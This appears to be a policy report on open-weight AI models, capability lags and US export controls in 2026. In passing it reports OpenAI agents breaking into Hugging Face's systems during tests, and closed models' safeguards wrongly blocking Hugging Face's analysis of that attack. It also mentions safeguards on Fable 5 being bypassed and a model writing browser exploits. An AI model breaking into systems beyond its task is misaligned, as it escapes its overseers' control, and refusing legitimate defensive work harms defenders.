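A developer that is slightly behind has less to lose by publishing. Customers who would hesitate to depend on a Chinese company's servers can run K3 on their own servers, and outsiders can improve it for free, as Sernau saw them do with LLaMA in 2023. Moonshot also sells access to K3 and can charge cloud companies that want to sell it too. An open model can hurt competitors even if it earns its developer nothing. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) argues that closed developers have to compete on price with a free alternative, even for customers who never use it.

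A developer gives up more by publishing the weights of a leading model, because it immediately loses exclusive access to that model's abilities. It also has to be confident beforehand that the model is safe, since it can't withdraw the weights if somebody later discovers a dangerous use.

Meta is the best-known American developer to change course. After the original LLaMA leaked, it published later Llama models deliberately and became a leading supporter of open weights. In April 2026 it followed Llama 4 with Muse Spark, a closed model. Meta has the same commercial and safety reasons as other developers to keep a strong model closed, but it isn't clear from this which of them led to the decision. Meta still offers some open models, and it signed the July letter defending open weights. Its change of course also applies only to new models.

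Woodward and Rogoyski observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba have replaced American companies like Meta as the leaders in open models. The Chinese companies' success has made American politicians more suspicious of open weights and the American technology industry more eager to defend them.

### The dispute over open weights

K3's launch alarmed Washington, where officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, 77 organisations signed the letter against such restrictions, according to PPC Land, and the list later grew to more than 200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. Google and OpenAI signed a little later, leaving Anthropic the only frontier laboratory that declined (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)).

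Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the company had never called for a ban and described open models without dangerous abilities as "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do little for safety, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

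Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run models on. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would lose customers to a good free one, but so would OpenAI and Google, which signed.

The letter's best-supported claim is that open weights make customers less dependent on a few suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A company running K3 on its own machines could have kept using it. There is less evidence so far that K3 will be cheap, since most of the seven providers on OpenRouter initially charged the same as Moonshot.

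The signatories also argue that outsiders can find flaws in open models and develop better safeguards. There is good evidence that they can find flaws, because Hossain and colleagues needed access to the weights to test what happens when they are altered. It is less clear whether openness makes models safer. Amodei doubts that it necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. Most defences failed in *TamperBench*, which gives him some support, but *Deep Ignorance* supports the signatories. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind *Deep Ignorance*, signed the letter and published its filtered models so that others could test them.

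An incident at Hugging Face supports the letter's claim about defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate using closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attempt to carry one out and blocked it, CBS News reports. Hugging Face then switched to open-weight models. One was the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026).

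Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the problem it described is plausible, because investigators have to analyse malicious code and filters can't easily distinguish that work from an attacker's. Still, one incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. A closed developer could also have solved the problem by giving Hugging Face a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does for some organisations with Mythos 5. That only works if the victim already has such access or can get it within hours.

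Amodei's strongest objection is that what holds for software may not hold for biology. A software company that learns of a flaw can often fix it within days. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Giving everyone the same model would then favour the attacker. He can cite the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines as evidence that defence is slow. His claim that a model could make an attack quick is a forecast, and he says that tests before release should settle it.

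UK AISI planned to test K3 further after its weights were public, using the broader set of cybersecurity tests it had given other open models. By then, a bad result could be used to warn defenders, but not to keep the model from anyone who had already downloaded it.

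## Compute, data and how long a lead lasts

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few companies could have trained it. A competitor that has read the published methods, hired experienced engineers and collected another model's answers still needs chips, data centres and some kinds of data that developers don't sell. These take longer to acquire than ideas, so they largely determine how far behind the competitor stays.

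### The gap in computing power

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI found an even wider gap for OpenAI. Developers use compute to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and most of it goes to experiments. A company with a tenth of the budget can test far fewer ideas, and it often can't afford to check whether a promising one still works in a very large model.

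A shortage of compute can push a company to invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs while it answers, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Epoch AI suggests that rich laboratories avoid some risky methods because a failed training run costs them many times more than it costs a smaller company. But some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in bigger training runs, so the companies with the most chips gain the most from them.

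Individual models differ by a similar amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch's estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is also speculative, but it is 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 scored only 147.4, so a company can evidently use a great deal of compute and gain little advantage.

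The gap in compute between American and Chinese developers may soon widen. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of GPUs. Chinese developers face export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry, although some smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less sure about what happens after that. It quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

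### Which data a competitor can replace

A shortage of ordinary text doesn't seem to be holding the followers back. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. These figures measure only quantity, so a leader could still have better text or choose it more carefully.

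Expert-made tasks are problems whose answers a program can check, such as a physics question written by a physicist. A competitor can hire its own experts to write them, or have a strong model write thousands of variations and pay people to check a sample, which is partly what distillation provides. No developer can stop others from doing either.

Training environments are simulated workplaces in which an agent attempts a task and a program scores the result. One might contain a copy of a software project with a known bug and a set of tests. Developers can build many such tasks from public code, just as SWE-Bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, takes its problems from 12 public repositories. Zhipu has also published slime, the software it uses for reinforcement learning. A realistic copy of an insurer's claims department would be harder to build, because the insurer's records and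 internal programs aren't public.

Epoch AI expects companies with little compute to need their own environments even if they distil other models. These companies may be managing to get them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu's announcement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the first large stage on ordinary text. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. If the claim is right, the company improved its model without repeating the first stage.

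Records of real use are the hardest to replace. A developer with many programmers as customers can see where they accept an agent's work, correct it or give up. A competitor can pay testers or use one model to simulate another's customers, but it will miss problems that nobody thought to simulate. It can also attract real users with low prices. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter are Chinese, though Epoch AI cautions that most people who use Claude probably don't do so through OpenRouter. A reader commenting on Interconnects suggests that customer data will help the leaders widen their lead. That is plausible, but the reader offers no measurements.

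### How far behind open models are

A capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching some level of ability and a follower matching it. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the strongest followers are usually open-weight and outsiders can test them.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those samples. When Epoch replaced this lenient test with a requirement that the open model's actual score be higher,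 the lag grew to six months.

The size of the lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, beating GPT-5, which had come out more than eight months earlier. Counting from GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind. Epoch counts from the day a frontier model first passed Kimi K2.6's score, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro did in November 2025, and that makes the lag about five months.

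CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measures a model's lag from the release date of the earlier model it matches. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, with roughly the abilities of GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own tests in advance, including some that developers couldn't have seen.

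To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $d_j$, then finds the values that best fit the formula

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-d_j)}}$$

Because the formula accounts for each task's difficulty, it can compare models that attempted different tasks. On CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The two models scored almost the same on school mathematics competitions, but on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%.

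AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put open models' lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and also had the models attack simulated company networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

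The upper end of AISI's range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best model for cyberattacks even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on that test must be more than seven months. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it handles long tasks badly.

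Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, has been tested enough to show how much results depend on the choice of test. The general index in the table below comes from Artificial Analysis, as used in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). Zhipu's claim and the two combined results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and the other two rows come from AISI.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Lag |
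| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming, by Zhipu's own account | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| General index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Several cybersecurity benchmarks combined | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Science, mathematics, software and cybersecurity combined | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
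| Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The estimated lag is shortest by Zhipu's own claim and longest when measured on the longest tasks. CAISI disputed Zhipu's claim because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Newer results are towards the long end. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity version of its index and was six to seven months behind. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. But in Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Finding a flaw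 comes before turning it into an attack, so a follower can match the leaders at finding flaws while still being well behind at exploiting them.

Lags have shown no clear trend since 2025. Epoch AI's figure has grown slightly from the three-month average it measured for January 2023 to October 2025, while AISI's has shrunk. Lags do seem shorter than they were in early 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but a capable open-weight reasoning model appeared only four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

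All of these measurements leave out models that nobody outside the developer can use. A developer finishes a model some time before releasing it, and may keep the strongest ones for itself or a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may therefore be too low. If a leader waits three months before releasing a model and a follower waits one, a four-month gap between their releases means the follower finished its model six months after the leader. The leader probably waits longer on average, because it is usually the first to decide whether a new ability is safe to sell.

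Rival closed models usually end a developer's exclusive hold on a level of capability before open models do. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. They scored 155.3 and 155.9 on Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, scored 156.6. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so none of the three companies could claim to be alone at that level of general ability for even a month.

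### Why better methods alone would take longer

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and wants to match the leader's current model. Its compute stays the same, but its algorithmic efficiency, the ability it gets from each unit of training compute, grows $g$-fold a year. After $t$ years its compute is worth $g^t$ times as much as at the start. It has made up the difference when $g^t=10$, so

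$$t=\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

Estimates of the real rate vary widely, so the values of $g$ below are assumptions, running from fairly slow progress to extremely fast progress.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Time to close a tenfold gap |
| --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years (25 months) |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years (15 months) |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years (7 months) |

Only the fastest of these rates, 60-fold a year, gives a time close to the measured lags, but that doesn't mean efficiency grows that fast. In May 2025 an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched the index score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about an eighth of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. For better methods alone to produce that saving in three months, efficiency would have to grow about 4,000-fold a year, so something else must account for most of the saving.

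Followers also catch up partly by buying more chips. If a follower's compute and efficiency both triple every year, its effective compute grows ninefold, and it closes a tenfold gap in about 13 months instead of 25. Distillation helps as well. If it cut the compute needed by a factor of four, only a 2.5-fold gap would remain, and the same follower would close it in five months. These inputs are also illustrative, but they show that a lag of a few months doesn't require extraordinary progress in methods.

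The follower has also usually started before the leader's release. DeepSeek was already working on its model when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so the three months between the two releases understate how long the model took to build. Anthropic may also have used more compute than it needed, since the first model to reach a given level rarely does so with the least compute possible. The follower may not have caught up as fully as its score suggests, as CAISI found with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

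### Staying ahead while losing every ability

The calculation above treats the leader's model as a fixed target, but the leader keeps improving and can use many of the same better methods. If both companies double their efficiency, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower chasing a leader that keeps moving. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, by which it absorbs a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Gan lets research speed up over time, but the main result is easier to see with constant rates. Let $r$ be the leader's pace in index points a month, $q$ the pace of the follower's own research, $\delta$ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and $G$ the gap in points. The gap then changes at the rate

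$$\frac{dG}{dt}=r-(q+\delta G)$$

When the gap is wide, the follower has more to copy and moves faster. When it is narrow, the follower has to rely on its own research. The gap settles where the two companies move at the same pace, $r=q+\delta G$, which gives

$$G=\frac{r-q}{\delta}$$

The follower then reaches every level $G/r$ months after the leader. The next table shows this lag for several sets of inputs. The inputs are illustrative and were chosen to give a starting lag like the one Epoch measured, so the resemblance isn't evidence for the model.

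| Case | $r$ | $q$ | $\delta$ | Gap | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 5 points | 4 months |
| Leader twice as fast | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 15 points | 6 months |
| Both twice as fast | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 10 points | 4 months |
| Half as much diffusion | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 10 points | 8 months |
| Leader twice as fast, half as much diffusion | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 30 points | 12 months |

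If the leader's pace doubles and nothing else changes, the gap triples but the lag grows by just two months, because the leader now covers the same number of points in half the time. However fast the leader goes, the lag can't exceed $1/\delta$, which is eight months when $\delta$ is 0.125, unless diffusion slows. These figures apply once the gap has settled. After a change, the gap takes five and a half months to move halfway to its new value.

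The starting case doesn't perfectly fit Epoch AI's data. Epoch measured an average gap of eight points, which the leader would take 6.4 months to cover at 1.25 points a month. That is closer to the six months Epoch found with its stricter test than to the four months it reported as its main result.

In the starting case, the leader always stays five points ahead, but the follower gains each of the leader's abilities four months later. A developer can therefore be right that nobody has caught up with it, while a government is right to worry that an ability it wanted restricted has spread. The developer is comparing two companies at the same moment, whereas the government is concerned with when a particular ability, such as writing a working attack on a web browser, becomes available to people the developer would have refused.

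GLM-5.3 shows why the second question matters. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who hadn't yet received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, even though it was half a year behind the best closed models at the time.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Four to seven months may be enough for a browser maker, which can send users an update, but a hospital with old equipment might need years. AISI also warns that a lag measured on past models doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

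Once a follower has an ability, the price of using it quickly falls. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. People can run such models on their own computers, so a hosting company can't block their access by refusing them service.

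A leader that stopped improving would keep its lead a little longer than the lag, because the follower would have less and less to copy as it got closer. In the starting case above, the follower would take five and a half months to catch up instead of four. The difference is much bigger in Gan's own calibration, where a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions too. They imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, a share nobody has measured.

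### Whether AI-assisted research will widen the gap

Frontier developers can run more copies of better models to help with their research than other developers can. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the benefit was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. If so, the leaders could extend their lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Followers will also have AI researchers, but fewer of them and a few months later. They can also rent the leaders' models, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude in its own research. If AI assistance doubled the pace of everyone's research, the table above suggests that the gap in points would double but the lag in months wouldn't change. If only the leader benefited, the lag would grow from four months to six.

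Progress may not continue at a constant rate, because better models would speed up work on the next ones. In Gan's full model, research with the same compute becomes ten times as fast between when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Half of that progress happens in the last three months of an 18-month period. A developer with a lead of a few months near the end would then have far more capable systems, and might be able to do something decisive with them before anyone else caught up. Gan offers this as a scenario, not a forecast, and the tenfold figure is an assumption.

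A shortage of chips might slow the acceleration. AI systems doing research can suggest more experiments than human researchers can, but running them takes compute, and experiments already use most of it. The shortage would limit how quickly the leading companies could improve, but it would limit companies with a tenth of the chips even more.

The leaders' decisions about release could matter more than their speed. If a developer kept its best research model inside the company, competitors could not copy the model's answers or pay to use it as an AI researcher. In the table, halving diffusion while doubling the leader's pace triples the lag to a year. The developer would still have to compete with the two or three other companies that can build a similar model without copying it.

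## Governments as controllers of the technology

Governments can help a developer keep control of its technology by slowing its spread, for example by keeping chips from foreign competitors. They can also take decisions away from the developer, as the US government did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The United States does both mainly through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under a 2018 law.

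Under that law, BIS can require a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad. This isn't quite a ban, because BIS can approve applications. It refuses nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial", but applicants have a real chance under "case-by-case review".

### Chips sold and smuggled

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are easier to control than ideas or files because few companies can make them and a buyer can't copy them. But a Chinese developer can use chips in another country, so as of December 2026, the rules depend on who holds the chips and where.

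| Who holds the chips | US rule in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A company in China | Licence needed: case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, presumption of denial for stronger ones |
| A Chinese-owned company outside China | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Another company outside China that rents computing power to Chinese customers | Licence needed if those customers get more than a set amount |

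The case-by-case review began on January 15, 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a seller to show that exports won't delay American customers' orders. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

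The 50% cap limits China's purchases relative to America's but sets no fixed total. If American customers buy twice as many H200s, the limit for China doubles. The policy still keeps the strongest chips out of reach, although a developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

A US licence also doesn't guarantee that the chips arrive. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) cited reports in January that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies to buy them only if necessary.

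A Chinese company can try to avoid restrictions on chip sales to China by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for chips, covered such sales, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad need a licence.

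*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), by FDD, a think tank that wants tighter controls, treats the guidance as an admission that American companies may have sold chips this way for over a year. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the guidance as a reminder that an older requirement still applied. Both could be right, since companies may ignore a requirement that nobody enforces. FDD doesn't know how many chips were involved. It points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but a boom in data-centre construction there would have raised orders anyway. The guidance also let companies keep running chips they had already bought without a licence.

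Smugglers hide the real buyer behind front companies and false paperwork. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. The diversion is still only suspected, and one case doesn't show how many chips smugglers move in total.

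BIS can impose large fines. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports. That was the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, so such fines deter sellers only if they think they are reasonably likely to get caught. BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement for 2026 and has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

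The controls seem to hinder China even though some chips get through. FDD cites a New York Times report that the Chinese military has sought Nvidia chips before and after the controls began, while also using more of Huawei's processors. The military probably wouldn't keep seeking Nvidia chips if the Chinese ones were good enough.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can rent chips instead of smuggling them. It can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights without moving the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the customer received no chip, software or technology.

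That changed on November 19, 2026, when a new rule took effect. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

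WilmerHale calls this notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But it is enough to train a good model slowly. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP amounts to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If a developer achieved 40% of that peak, which is an assumption, the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 would take

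$$\frac{5.8\times10^{24}}{0.4\times7.5\times10^{17}}\approx1.9\times10^{7}\text{ seconds}$$

or a little over seven months. That is a long time when open models are only months behind the leaders, and it leaves out the experiments that use most of a developer's compute. However, the limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a developer could apparently spread its experiments over several unconnected ones.

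The rule also applies if a data centre later changes its customers. An operator that imported chips for local businesses needs a licence before it rents them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one. If a data centre won't provide enough information to check who its customers are, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the violation.

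Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The rule may be open to challenge in court. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed that power. BIS now also claims that some earlier rentals broke existing rules, a claim Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

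### The order to Anthropic

The letter that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, applied export controls to AI models. It was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company for a particular item without BIS first publishing a general rule. BIS had already sent such letters to Nvidia about chips. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, Anthropic now needed a licence to make its Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

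A report that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards triggered the export controls, and the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But the law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had shown the government the model before releasing it and had worked with officials to reduce the risks.

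The United States had previously planned to control model weights, but not access to a model on its developer's own servers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-5 may have fallen below that threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software wasn't an export.

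Mayer Brown also found it unusual that the letter covered people from Canada and France, when one of its legal grounds concerns the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get the technology. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls soon afterwards, which may have left the legal question for a future case.

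On June 26, four days before lifting the restrictions, the Commerce Department allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that the government was now controlling which companies could have the new models. Anthropic still had the weights and ran the servers, but it no longer had the final say over which customers could use them.

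An order like this works quickly because it applies to a company that the government can locate, that has a business to protect and that can switch off its servers. This order was also poorly targeted, since Americans lost access along with the foreigners it was aimed at. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information on users' nationality. That might make a future order more precise.

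The longer-term drawback is that foreign customers have less reason to rely on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals until 2000 and kept the power to deny the service in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Most countries can't afford to train a frontier model, but they can download a Chinese one instead of relying on an American one.

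### Review before release

Ten days before the letter, on June 2, the White House issued an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days so that officials can examine its cyber abilities and other security risks. HSF Kramer notes that the order explicitly does not create a mandatory licence or clearance. By late June, the government had not published the review procedures or defined the "covered frontier models" they would apply to.

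Events that month made the review look less voluntary. OpenAI previewed its next models for the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Ruwitch and Simon describe this as letting the administration screen users. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider release.

HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer not to cooperate with the government. That seems right, especially for a company with many foreign customers. A developer therefore has a strong reason to accept the government's requests even when it could legally refuse them. But Anthropic had cooperated before releasing Fable 5 and received the letter anyway, so cooperating doesn't guarantee that a developer can keep its model on sale.

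Review before release also comes too late for some problems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests. Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators pay too little attention to such internal use.

The last chance to keep an open-weight model from spreading is before its developer publishes the weights. The American and British testing institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, but they had no power to make a Chinese company wait. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that governments should make open models meet safety requirements instead of banning them. The United States could apply such requirements to American developers, and perhaps to American companies that host foreign models, but not to Moonshot's decision to publish.

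### Foreign models and downloaded files

During the summer, some officials suggested they would restrict Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had neither banned the models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. It was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases. The November rule concerned chips and computing power, and it formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unused control on weights. In December 2026, US export controls therefore did not stop an American business from downloading and running Kimi K3.

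Putting Moonshot on the Entity List wouldn't stop that either. The list restricts exports to the foreign organisations on it, so Moonshot could find it harder to get American technology, but existing copies of K3 would remain. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 over alleged help to the Chinese military, and it has kept releasing strong open-weight models.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious one, because most people need a hosting company to run K3. A government could forbid companies in its own country to offer the model. But users could then turn to a foreign host, and a criminal group with enough money could rent or buy the chips itself.

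Woodward and Rogoyski point to the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and open-source code, and the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000. AI should be easier to restrict because K3, unlike encryption, doesn't run on an ordinary computer. That advantage shrinks as smaller models gain the same abilities.

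A ban on American open-weight models would do even less to hold back China. An essay in Just Security argues that it probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress and would push other countries towards Chinese models. China's government has the most direct power over K3's successor. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might restrict future models, for instance if somebody used one to attack Chinese interests.

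### Holding the technology in or preparing for its spread

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for non-proliferation, in which governments keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They compare AI chips with the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. They want governments to track the chips and stop smuggling, and developers to protect their models' weights from theft. For rival states, they propose deterrence, including the threat of sabotaging a dangerous AI project.

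The case for government control is strongest in biology, where, as Amodei warned, building a defence could take far longer than preparing an attack. Even an imperfect barrier would help a lot if it stopped most would-be attackers. The United States and China also share an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists, so they might cooperate on this even while competing in other areas.

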